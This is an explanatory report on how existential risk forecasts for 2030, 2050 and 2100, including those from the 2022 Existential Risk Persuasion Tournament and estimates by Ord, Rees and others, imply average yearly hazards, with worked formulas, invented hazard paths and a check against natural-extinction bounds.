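# What existential risk forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply about yearly risk

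## How forecasts for several dates imply a yearly risk

Existential risk forecasters estimate the probability of events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They also forecast lesser disasters, such as one that kills a tenth of the world's population. The causes they consider include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. They usually give the chance that an event will have happened by some date, such as 2030, 2050, 2100 or the end of "this century". The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, collected forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 from subject experts and from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts.

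People who use these forecasts often want to know the risk in any one year. A government choosing between protection now and protection in 2060 needs to know when the risk is greatest, and a philosopher asking how long humanity can expect to last needs to know whether the risk ever declines. We can't answer either question from a probability for a single date, but probabilities for two or more dates give us some information about both.

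Suppose a forecaster, starting in January 2023, puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 10% by the end of 2050 and 12% by the end of 2100. The forecaster has assigned ten percentage points to the first 28 years and only two to the next 50. This implies a yearly risk of about 0.38% through 2050 and about 0.045% afterwards, a fall of more than eightfold. If the yearly risk stayed at its earlier level, the chance by the end of 2100 would be about 25%. The forecaster may expect the world to become that much safer around mid-century, or may not have considered what the two numbers imply together.

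### From cumulative probability to hazard

The conversion comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that actuaries and engineers use to study lifetimes. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, applied it to humanity, following a suggestion that one could draw up a mortality table for the species as one does for individuals. He concluded that nobody knows enough to fill in a sensible table, but the definitions still apply.

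Write F(t) for the cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by date t. The survival function is what remains, S(t) = 1 − F(t). The hazard is the rate at which survival probability drains away, relative to the amount still left:

λ(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

Dividing by S(t) makes the hazard the risk at time t given that the event has not happened before t. For example, the hazard of death is high at age 103 because people who reach that age have a high chance of dying within the year. A newborn has only a small chance of dying at 103, because few people live that long.

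Forecasters do not supply a curve, only a few points on it, so the hazard at each moment stays out of reach. Its average between two dates does not. The right-hand side of the definition is minus the slope of ln S(t), so the hazard summed from date a to date b equals ln S(a) − ln S(b). Dividing by the number of years gives the average:

average hazard = −ln[S(b)/S(a)] / (b − a)

The ratio S(b)/S(a) is the chance that a world that has reached date a without a catastrophe will also reach date b without one. In the opening example, it is 0.88/0.90, or about 0.978, which leaves a 2.2% chance of catastrophe in the second half of the century. The negative natural logarithm of this ratio is 0.0225, and dividing that by fifty years gives a risk of 0.045% a year.

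A version in whole years may be easier to picture. Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, needed yearly figures for an economic model of whether faster science is worth its dangers. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, assumes that the chance of the event is some constant h in every year between a and b. A world that is safe at a must then get through b − a years, each with probability 1 − h, so S(b) = S(a) × (1 − h)^(b − a). Solving for h:

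h = 1 − [S(b)/S(a)]^(1/(b − a))

The two formulas give slightly different quantities, since λ is a continuous rate and h is the chance of an event within a twelve-month period. They are linked by h = 1 − e^(−λ). When λ is 10% a year, h is 9.5%. In the opening example λ is 0.3763% and h is 0.3756%, a smaller difference than any forecast of this kind can resolve. From here on, "implied hazard" means the average yearly risk between two forecast dates, and either number can be used for it.

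### Why subtraction misleads

A quicker method is to subtract the earlier cumulative probability from the later one and divide by the number of years between them. For the opening example, this gives 2 points over fifty years, or 0.04% a year, compared with the correct 0.045%. The result is too low partly because the method leaves out the division by S(a), which spreads the risk after 2050 over all possible worlds, including those where catastrophe has already happened. It also leaves out the further worlds lost to catastrophe during the interval.

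Both omissions lower the estimate, so subtraction always understates the hazard. The error grows for later dates, when less survival probability is left, and high forecasts make it substantial. A forecaster who expects a constant hazard of 1.32% a year would give 10% by 2030, 31% by 2050 and 64% by 2100. Subtraction gives yearly risks of 1.25% up to 2030, 1.04% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.67% from 2050 to 2100. The yearly risk appears to fall by almost half, entirely because of the arithmetic.

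Subtraction is nearly exact when the probabilities are small, because S(t) stays close to 1. If the forecasts are 0.1% by 2030 and 0.35% by 2050, subtraction and the exact formula agree to within about a quarter of one per cent. Many extinction forecasts are this small, so subtraction is good enough for them. Forecasts of 10% and above need the logarithm.

### The constant-hazard benchmark

If yearly risk is constant, the probability of surviving to time t is S(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the hazard rate. When probabilities are small, the cumulative probability of catastrophe, F(t), is very nearly λt, so it grows in proportion to the time elapsed. A set of forecasts implies rising or falling risk if its cumulative probability grows faster or slower than this, so the result depends on how the years are counted.

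XPT questions covered events "by the end of" each target year, and the tournament finished late in 2022, so Clancy counts from the start of 2023. The intervals ending in 2030, 2050 and 2100 are therefore 8, 20 and 50 years long, and the forecasts cover 8, 28 and 78 years in total. Under a constant hazard, small probabilities for the three dates should be in a ratio of about 1 : 3.5 : 9.75. This report uses the same count for all forecasts made in 2022 and takes every target date to mean the end of that year.

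Clancy subtracts 2023 from 2030 and gets seven years. This raises the implied hazard before 2030 by about 14% but hardly changes it for the later intervals, which are twenty and fifty years long by either count. The effect is small compared with the disagreements among forecasters, but it can make a constant hazard appear to fall, and it explains small differences between his published rates and those calculated here.

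A forecaster who assumes a constant yearly risk and gives 0.1% by 2030 should give 0.35% by 2050 and 0.97% by 2100. At the same constant risk, 1% by 2030 implies 3.5% and 9.3%. The ratios shrink as the probabilities grow, so 10% by 2030 implies 31% and 64%, or roughly 1 : 3.1 : 6.4. If a forecaster gives figures only for 2050 and 2100, the later figure should be about 2.8 times the earlier one if both are small. In the opening example, the later figure is 1.2 times the earlier one.

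### Level, rising, falling, stepwise, and the hump

The hazard path is how the hazard changes over time. A term structure is the set of probabilities that a person or group gives for several dates. The table uses invented figures to show the term structures that five simple hazard paths would produce.

| Path | Hazard per year, 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 | Probability by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
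|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| Rising | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 11.7% |
| Falling | 0.30% | 0.10% | 0.02% | 2.4% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Stepwise | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 13.4% |
| Hump | 0.05% | 0.30% | 0.05% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 8.5% |

The cumulative probability climbs in every row, even the one where the danger has almost disappeared by the end, so it is easy to misread. Sandberg recommends plotting survival on a logarithmic scale, where the line's downward slope equals the hazard. A level path is then a straight line, a rising path gets steeper, and a falling path flattens out. A stepwise path is two straight pieces that meet at a kink, and a hump is a steep stretch with gentler ones on either side.

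A level hazard fits dangers that do not depend on how old humanity is. The fossil record gives rough support for it, since palaeontologists have long found that species within a family die out at a constant rate (van Valen's law). In Sandberg's reading of the later literature, a constant rate is still a fair approximation, though one study of foraminifera, which are single-celled marine organisms, found that the extinction rate rose from 0.08 per million years for a species one million years old to 0.17 at forty million. Individual people face a rising hazard because old bodies are frailer. Humanity as a whole would face one if new dangerous technologies each added to the risk, and Sandberg expects at least some rise of this kind in the present era. A falling hazard needs something that makes the world safer, such as a cure, a treaty, or people living on more than one planet.

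The implied hazard is an average, so different patterns of yearly risk can produce the same figure. An average of 0.2% a year for 2031 to 2050 could come from a steady 0.2%, from 0.1% in the 2030s followed by 0.3% in the 2040s, or from nineteen years with no risk and one year with a 3.9% chance of disaster. In Clancy's model, the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic jumps at some date after 2030. The date can't be worked out from the forecasts, so he has to try a range of dates. The later the jump, the higher the rate after it must be to reach the same total by 2050.

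### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction between state risks and step risks, according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. A state risk comes from being in a particular state, and it builds up with the time spent there. For example, if no one tries to deflect asteroids, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one does so by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new state, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The wiki's clearest example is the arrival of advanced AI.

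In Sandberg's simplest model of state risk, disasters arrive at a rate λ and each has a probability p of killing everybody, which gives the survival curve e^(−pλt) and a constant hazard. A step risk instead adds a single impulse to the hazard. If a transition has an 80% chance of going well, survival probability drops by a fifth when it happens. On a logarithmic plot, the survival line falls vertically at that point, then continues at its old slope.

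The terms "stepwise hazard path" and "step risk" are easy to confuse. In a stepwise hazard path, yearly risk moves to a new level and stays there because a state risk has changed. A step risk on a known date causes a spike in the hazard, which then returns to its earlier level. Nuclear weapons look like a state risk, since the danger has persisted for as long as the arsenals have.

When a transition happens does not affect the cumulative probability of catastrophe by a late enough date, provided the hazard afterwards does not depend on the timing. If there is no other risk, a transition with a 20% chance of catastrophe gives a cumulative probability of 20% by 2100, whether it happens in 2035 or 2080. The forecast for 2050 would be 20% in the first case and zero in the second.

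Forecasters do not know the date of the transition, and their uncertainty spreads the spike over many years, so that it resembles a declining state risk. Suppose the transition has a 2% chance of arriving in any year, given that it has not arrived yet, and a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe when it comes. The cumulative probabilities of catastrophe are then 3.0% by 2030, 8.6% by 2050 and 15.8% by 2100, and the implied hazards for the periods ending in those years are 0.38%, 0.30% and 0.16% a year. The hazard falls by more than half, although the transition would be as dangerous in 2095 as in 2025, because as years pass without a catastrophe it becomes more likely that the transition has already happened and gone well.

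"Risk per century" is a poor unit for a one-off danger. A forecaster who expects a single transition, probably this century, with a 20% chance of going wrong can truthfully report a 20% risk this century. A reader who assumes the same risk in every century will conclude that humanity has a 33% chance of lasting five centuries, while the forecaster's own estimate is 80%. It would be clearer to ask separately how risky the transition is and when it will come.

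How much of the total risk comes from transitions is disputed. The wiki entry argues that most of it does, because natural risks tend to be state risks, man-made risks tend to be step risks, and man-made risks are much larger than natural ones. The weakest of these claims is that man-made risks tend to be step risks, since nuclear arsenals and the capacity to engineer a virus are both man-made and are dangerous for as long as they exist. Bostrom's case rests on AI in particular. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of his book, he judges the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI itself.

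### The time of perils

The most discussed hazard path in this literature is one in which risk is unusually high now or soon and later falls to a very low level. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many worlds gaining the power to destroy themselves, some of which limit that power in time while others perish. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, gives the idea a formal statement, which he calls the time of perils hypothesis. For N centuries humanity faces a risk r per century. If it survives them, the risk drops to a much lower rate, r′. The number of further centuries humanity can expect to survive is then

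[1 − (1 − r)^N] × (1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × (1 − r′)/r′

If the risk stays at 20% per century forever, the expected number of centuries humanity survives is four. If it is 20% this century and 0.1% in each century after that, the expected number is 800. Forecasters with either view would give the same answer for 2100. Thorstad argues that the enormous value some philosophers attach to preventing extinction depends on the second view, and he thinks the evidence for it is thin.

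The size of the drop in risk matters as much as the drop itself. In the opening example, the hazard after 2050 would come to 4.4% per century if it lasted. That is about an eighth of the earlier rate, but a world facing extinction at this rate could still expect only about 22 more centuries. Such a drop in the forecasts is consistent with a time of perils but does not establish one.

A level hazard through 2100 would not rule out a time of perils. Sagan's progression has no timetable, and Thorstad's definition refers to several centuries of high risk, so the hazard could stay level from 2023 to 2100 and fall only after the last date anyone has forecast. The forecasts can reveal a time of perils only if it ends this century, in which case the hazard would either fall from the start or rise and then fall.

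*Charting the precipice*, a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines the possibility that well-behaved advanced AI ends the danger, and lists 18 premises this may require. In other futures it describes, technology keeps raising the risk faster than people learn to manage it, or humanity gets through one dangerous period only to enter another. Each future implies a different path for yearly risk after 2100, and forecasts that stop in 2100 cannot show which to expect. Sepulveda-Jimenez fitted several model structures to the tournament's extinction forecasts. The median chance of an unrecoverable collapse within a thousand years ranged from about 1% to about 49%, almost entirely because of the structure he assumed.

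### Impossible forecasts and odd ones

Some sets of forecasts cannot all be true. If a person forecasts a 5% risk by 2050 and 4% by 2100, no sequence of yearly risks fits, because a catastrophe that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2100. The formula gives a hazard of about −0.02% a year between those dates, which is meaningless. Such forecasts are incoherent whatever the facts about the world, so at least one of the probabilities must change. The error can be large or trivial, and someone working with very small probabilities may make it by misplacing a decimal point.

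Other sets of forecasts are coherent but imply a strange path for the yearly risk. Take 3% by 2030, 3.1% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, which are coherent because the probability never falls from one date to the next. They imply a hazard of 0.38% a year until 2030, 0.005% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.15% a year from 2050 to 2100. The yearly risk drops to about a seventieth of its earlier level for twenty years and then grows almost thirtyfold. One could invent a history to match, with a crisis in the 2020s, a long peace, and a new weapon late in the century, but most people shown this path would probably want to revise their forecasts. The 10% and 12% in the opening example are a milder case, since many thoughtful people expect the danger to peak before 2050.

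An incoherent set of forecasts cannot describe anyone's considered view. A coherent but odd set may be exactly what the forecaster thinks, or it may come from rounding, from the wording of the question, or from answering for each date without checking the earlier answers. The numbers alone are not enough to tell which. Equal probabilities for two dates, such as 10% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, are a borderline case. They are coherent, but they imply a hazard of exactly zero for the fifty years between, which hardly anyone would defend if asked directly.

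## Single estimates for a whole century

Many of the best-known forecasts of existential risk give one probability for one date. Anyone who wants a yearly rate from them must assume how the risk changes over time, and most people assume it stays constant. The forecasts also refer to different events over different periods, and these differences need to be sorted out before anyone calculates a yearly rate.

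### Four estimates and their events

The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century* (2003), put the odds that our present civilisation on Earth survives to the end of the century at "no better than fifty-fifty". Writers usually quote this as a 50% risk, but his phrase means a risk of at least 50%. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* treats it as an estimate of the collapse of civilisation, while *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) treats it as an estimate of human extinction. Collapse is closer to Rees's words, since a civilisation can fall without everyone dying.

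In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford for their best guesses about the chances of various disasters. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100, from all causes, was 19%.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in six. The term covers extinction and also lesser outcomes, such as a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Ord attributed about 10 percentage points to "unaligned AI", meaning AI whose aims conflict with ours, and about 3 to engineered pandemics. He attributed about 0.1 percentage points each to nuclear war and climate change.

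Willard Wells, in *Apocalypse When?* (2009), gave a yearly figure instead, a 0.3% to 0.4% annual chance of extinction as of 2009.

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so existential catastrophe is at least as likely as extinction over the same period. Yet Ord's estimate of one in six for existential catastrophe is lower than the survey's 19% for extinction, and it covers a slightly longer period. He was therefore more optimistic than the median respondent in 2008.

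### Turning them into yearly rates

Michael Aird (2020) gathered these and dozens of other estimates in a public spreadsheet. At least one version of it has columns, which Aird or a later editor may have added, that turn each estimate of total risk into a yearly rate and then into a rate per century. The method is the constant-hazard formula, with the year of publication as the start. Doing the same calculation afresh gives these figures:

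| Estimate | Event | Stated probability | Years covered | Constant hazard per year | Same hazard over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation ends by 2100 | At least 50% | 97 | 0.71% | 51% |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Human extinction before 2100 | 19% | 92 | 0.23% | 20% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | One in six | 100 | 0.18% | 17% |
| Wells, 2009 | Human extinction | 0.3–0.4% a year | 1 | 0.3–0.4% | 26–33% |

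The spreadsheet has 0.19% for Ord because it starts from 17%, while the table starts from one in six. Changing the end date makes a larger difference. *High risk, low reward* applies Ord's one in six to the period ending in 2100, which is only 80 years, so the hazard rises to 0.23% a year, the same as the survey's. Ord asked readers to take no more than an order of magnitude from his numbers, so neither discrepancy affects his position much. Using such a rate to two decimal places in a model assumes more precision than he claimed.

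Converting an estimate to a yearly risk requires a time horizon, and some estimates don't have one. In 2002 Bostrom gave a probability of at least 25%, with no date, that an existential disaster will "do us in", and the cells for his yearly rate contain only an error message. The 2008 survey's medians for separate causes (5% for superintelligent AI and 2% for an engineered pandemic, for example) may also lack a time horizon. According to Aird, the appendix to the review by Beard and colleagues states that the survey set no time frame for them. Aird thinks the appendix is wrong about this but isn't certain.

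Converting the forecasts to yearly rates also hides which event each one is about. The spreadsheet combines eight yearly rates into a mean of 0.22% and a median of 0.19%, but Rees's forecast is about civilisation, Ord's is about existential catastrophe, and several others are about extinction. The eight also include the philosopher Will MacAskill's estimate of a 1% existential risk for the twenty-first century, or about 0.01% a year. Rees's rate is more than fifty times that, and their average doesn't estimate the risk of any particular event.

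### A yearly rate that isn't level

Even an estimate published as a yearly rate may come from a model in which the risk changes over time. In *Apocalypse Now*, Simpson (2016) put the risk of global catastrophe at 0.2% a year for the coming century. He used the doomsday argument, in which each of us reasons as if drawn at random from all the humans who will ever live. Finding ourselves among the first 1% would then be surprising, which counts against a very long and populous future.

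Simpson concludes that the probability of a total of N human births is proportional to 1/N², for any N larger than the number of births so far, r. The chance that the total exceeds N is then r/N, so the risk of humanity ending in a given year is roughly that year's births divided by all births up to then. If births stay level, this yearly risk falls as past births accumulate. Starting from 0.2%, it would be 0.17% after one century and 0.07% after ten. Humanity would have a one in three chance of lasting those ten centuries, compared with about 14% if the yearly risk stayed at 0.2%. The risk over the first century is similar in both cases (16.7% and 18.1%), so Simpson's 0.2% is a fair summary of the period he applied it to but a poor guide to later ones. Wells started from similar reasoning and updated on other evidence, and his rate also applies to a particular date.

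### What the numbers rest on

The four estimates come from very different procedures, none of them strong. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that quantify existential hazards and found that 45% relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to models, data or analytical arguments. They graded each method on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness in setting policy. They class Rees's estimate as an individual opinion given without clear reasoning, a method they grade low to medium for rigour and very low for handling uncertainty. Surveys that average opinions do slightly better, with medium for rigour and low for handling uncertainty. They grade the doomsday argument very low on everything except accessibility, but say it can help someone choose a starting probability before looking at the evidence.

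Sandberg and Bostrom wanted readers to take the results of their 2008 survey "with a grain of salt". People who answer a survey at a conference have often just been talking to one another, so their guesses are not independent. Aird, writing as MichaelA in the post that announced his spreadsheet, *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), reports that only 13 people seem to have taken part. He adds that the 19% probably influenced his choice of career, and that he expected Ord's numbers to be repeated in the same way for another dozen years. He collected estimates to stop readers from anchoring on one or two of them. But many of the people in the collection had seen each other's figures, and people who study existential risk may be more pessimistic than average to begin with.

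Some figures were not meant as predictions. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, separate estimates made to predict an event from those made to rank priorities or to let different groups work together. They put the 10% chance of extinction by 2100 in the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, in the last category. On their reading, Nicholas Stern needed a figure to justify a discount rate, and he chose one that his audience would not find too low. At a constant hazard it comes to 0.11% a year, but Aird left it out of his database because it was not a forecast.

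### Three paths to one in six

Suppose that Ord's one in six is exactly right. Over the hundred years from the start of 2021 to the end of 2120, the yearly hazards must then add up to about 0.182, because −ln(5/6) is 0.182. Nothing in the estimate settles how they are distributed. Here are three invented paths that all reach the same total:

- On a level path, the hazard is 0.182% in every year.
- On a path with a spike, the hazard is 1.5% a year from 2035 to 2045 and 0.02% in every other year.
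- On a slowly rising path, the hazard climbs in a straight line from 0.05% a year in 2021 to 0.315% in 2120.

| Path | Probability by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | by 2120 | Risk from 2051 to 2120, if no catastrophe by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.8% | 5.3% | 13.6% | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| Spike | 0.2% | 15.5% | 16.4% | 16.7% | 1.4% |
| Slow rise | 0.6% | 2.7% | 11.7% | 16.7% | 14.4% |

The probability by 2050 varies almost sixfold between these paths. The spike and the slow rise are both consistent with Ord's estimate, but a government that believed in the spike would put nearly all its effort into the next 25 years, while one that believed in the slow rise would want protection that improves over the whole century.

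A forecaster with Ord's views might expect any of these paths. The level path fits state risks such as nuclear arsenals, and the slow rise fits a world in which laboratories keep adding dangerous techniques. The spike fits the view that most of the risk comes from advanced AI and that it will probably arrive in the 2030s or 2040s. AI accounts for about 60% of Ord's total, so the level path, which the standard conversion gives, is probably the worst match for how he divided the risk between causes. Uncertainty about the arrival date would spread the spike over more years but would not make the yearly risk constant.

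### Beyond the last date

The paths differ more when extended to a thousand years. If the risk stays at one in six every century, humanity has a (5/6)¹⁰ chance of lasting ten centuries, or about 16%. If the danger ends completely in 2120, the chance is 5/6, or about 83%. If each of the invented paths continues at the hazard it has reached in 2120, the chance is 16% for the level path, 70% for the spike and 5% for the slow rise. The same estimate for one century is therefore compatible with a chance of lasting the millennium as low as 5% or as high as 83%.

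Aird also lists Ord's estimate, from *The Precipice*, of about a one in two chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfils its potential. This estimate rules out a constant risk, because at any constant rate above zero the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is zero. At one in six per century, the chance of having avoided it falls below one half within four centuries.

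Ord gives humanity a 5/6 chance of reaching 2120 without a catastrophe and a one-half chance of eventually achieving its potential. Achieving that potential requires avoiding catastrophe, so if humanity reaches 2120 without one, its chance of avoiding one from then on must be at least 0.5 ÷ 0.833, or 60%. The total risk after 2120 is therefore at most 40%. It may be lower, because humanity could avoid every catastrophe and still fall short of its potential.

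Even two numbers don't determine how the risk changes over time. The hazard could fall by about a quarter from each century to the next, giving a risk of 17% in the first century, 13% in the second and 9% in the third. It could also stay at one in six for four centuries and then drop to zero, which gives a total risk of 48%, close enough to Ord's rounded figure. On the second path, the risk would not have fallen at all by 2400.

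### One in six as a permanent rate

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, rounds the estimates by Rees, Ord and the Oxford conference to a risk of 20%. He uses this figure as the risk per century in a model he credits to Ord and the researcher Thomas Adamczewski. The model gives every century of human life the same value v and the same risk r, and treats every existential catastrophe as extinction.

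If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r, so the gain is f × r × v/r, or f × v, which does not depend on r. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. When the risk is high, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the future it saves is likely to be short.

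The value is much higher if the risk later falls. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and 0.1% in each century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth almost 17 centuries of human life, about 170 times its value if the risk stays constant. Thorstad calculates a value of 16 centuries when a risk of 20% lasts for two centuries before dropping to 0.1%. If the 20% risk lasts for fifty centuries, the value is again a tenth of a century.

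An obvious objection is that the people whose figures he uses were talking only about this century. The survey asked about extinction before 2100, and Rees's estimate stopped at the end of the century. Ord's one in two contradicts a permanent rate. A constant 20% per century therefore does not describe what any of them believed.

*High risk, low reward* partly allows for this, since Thorstad defines pessimism there as a view about the present century and treats the constant rate as a separate assumption of the model. He argues that anyone who drops this assumption must explain why the risk would later fall. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technology has given people unprecedented power to destroy. Future technology will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning might lead one to expect the risk to rise. Expecting it to fall requires a separate argument that people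 will soon learn to manage these dangers.

Ord argues that humanity is like a young person who will grow wiser. It could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, even if individuals did not change much, and would then reduce the risk. Thorstad replies that Ord gives little detail about why this should happen or how it would lower the risk far enough. He takes unity as a test case. A government acting for all of humanity would have twenty times as many people to protect as one whose country holds 5% of the world's population, and fewer than seven times as many as China's or India's. He concludes that unity would make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important, which is far less than the pessimist needs. But a government that cares twenty times as much might cut the risk by more or less than a factor of twenty. If it cut the risk by exactly that factor, 20% per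 century would become 1%. The one-tenth cut in this century's risk that Thorstad considers would then be worth only 1.6 centuries, even if the danger lasted just two centuries.

Thorstad has more respect for an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020). In Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard increases with consumption and decreases with spending on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption means less to them and survival means more, so they move workers and research into safety. The hazard may rise for several centuries and then fall exponentially towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists think it comes from technology. The result also requires societies to spend the ideal amount on safety, but safety is a global public good, and each country would rather leave the expense to others.

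In a footnote he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI itself ends the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This leaves a large gap, particularly in the reply to Ord. If Ord's 10% for AI is a step risk, run only once, this century, and the rest of his one in six recurs, the recurring risk is about 7% per century. Even if people become no wiser, the chance of lasting ten centuries is then 42%, compared with 16% if the whole one in six recurs.

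The pessimist can also reply from history. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and at a risk of one in six per century, its chance of lasting that long would be effectively zero. The risk must therefore have been far lower for most of the past, and a risk that has risen can presumably fall again. Whether it does depends on what raised it. Nuclear weapons and the knowledge of how to engineer a virus will not go away by themselves, so Thorstad is right to ask what mechanism would reduce those dangers. A danger that comes from a single transition falls when the transition ends.

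## Natural disasters and nuclear war in the 2022 tournament

The same XPT forecasters estimated each danger for 2030, 2050 and 2100, so we can check whether they expected the yearly risk to change. Natural disasters make a good test of the method, because asteroids and volcanoes should be about as dangerous in 2090 as they are now. Nuclear war could become more or less likely over the century.

### How the tournament worked

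The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the institute's post on the AI results, reverses these two numbers, but her own table lists 88 superforecasters answering a single question, so there must have been more than 80. Bridget Williams, who co-wrote the post on biological risks, says the superforecasters had either earned the label in a 2015 study or done very well in later contests run by the company Good Judgment. The institute found its experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk.

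This recruitment probably favoured experts who were already worried. According to readers' comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays a lot of attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The comments also say that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

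The tournament had four stages. According to Clancy, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only experts and forecast again. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the participants debated and revised their forecasts again. The medians below come from the final stage, which closed on 31 October 2022.

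Ordinary tournaments reward accurate forecasts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that this works badly for existential risk, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find near-term events that can stand in for distant ones. The XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted the answers of the other superforecasters and the experts, and the closest predictions scored highest. The hope is that someone who can predict a well-informed group's answers also knows the evidence behind them.

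Some evidence suggests that people who do well on this measure also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody yet knows whether their long-range forecasts are accurate. The superforecasters beat the experts on it mainly because they were better at predicting one another, which may only show that they are a small community who talk to each other a lot. The payment rule also matters when calculating yearly risk, because any jump in the implied hazard at 2030 coincides with a change in what forecasters were paid for.

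In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of argument, with prizes for persuasion, changed neither group's views much. They suggest that people look for confirming evidence more freely when there is little risk that events will prove them embarrassingly wrong. If so, the forecasts for 2100 are more prone to this bias than those for 2030 and 2050.

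According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the short-range questions now have known answers, on subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. The institute is using these results to study how forecasters' accuracy over a few years relates to their forecasts of long-term risk.

### Natural disasters as a control

The tournament asked about disasters not caused by people, except natural pandemics, which a separate survey covered. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The superforecasters' median forecasts were as follows.

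| Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year, 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | 1 in 2.0 million | 1 in 2.0 million | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Natural catastrophe | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 1 in 310,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The extinction forecasts fit a constant yearly risk almost exactly. At the yearly risk implied by the 0.0004% forecast for 2030, the risk would be 0.0014% by 2050 and 0.0039% by 2100, close to the stated 0.0043%. Such numbers seem hard to reach by intuition, so many of the superforecasters probably took a yearly rate from the geological record and multiplied it by the number of years. If everyone did this, the same person would be in the middle at every date, and the medians would keep the same proportions as the individual forecasts.

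The catastrophe forecasts also don't fit a constant yearly risk. The yearly risk they imply nearly doubles after 2030 and rises by another eighth after 2050. If it stayed at the level implied by the 0.0026% forecast for 2030, the total risk would be 0.009% by 2050 and 0.025% by 2100, about half the 2100 forecast.

The forecasters may have expected the yearly risk to rise. Impacts and eruptions are not about to become twice as frequent, but the number of deaths also depends on how vulnerable people are. A world that relies more on long supply chains and electric grids might lose a tenth of its population in an eruption that it would once have withstood. However, this vulnerability would have to grow mostly between the 2020s and the 2040s and then almost stop growing. A simpler explanation is that the forecast for 2030 is too low. If it had been 0.0043%, the yearly risk would have been level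 until 2050. That differs from the actual forecast by less than two chances in 100,000, a difference that few people can perceive when choosing a number.

The method can recover a constant hazard, at least when forecasters start from a rate, but it can also produce a twofold rise where there is probably none. In the other forecasts, a change in implied hazard of less than a factor of two, particularly one at 2030, may therefore come from the way people answer. This rough margin of error could well be wider for subjects with no geological record to guide forecasters. One success and one failure are too few to measure it properly, and the success may be partly luck.

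### The bound from survival

The level of the natural extinction forecasts can be checked separately from their pattern over time. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use only the fact that humans have survived for a long time. They assume a constant extinction rate μ. High values of μ make our survival an extraordinary piece of luck. The calculation asks how much luck we should be willing to believe in:

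μ = −ln(L) / t

Here L is the chance of lasting t years at a yearly extinction rate μ. If t is 200,000 years, roughly the age of the older Ethiopian fossils of modern humans, our species would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving until now at a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, and a one-in-ten chance at 1 in 87,000. If t is instead about two million years, the time since the genus *Homo* emerged, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance falls to 1 in 870,000.

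The superforecasters' rate of 1 in 2 million is below all of these limits. The limits also cover disease, so a fair comparison should include the superforecasters' survey forecast for natural pandemics, a further 0.0018% by 2100. Together they come to about 1 in 1.3 million a year, still below the tightest limit. Ord's own estimate of natural risk in *The Precipice*, 0.01% per century or 1 in a million a year, is also below it.

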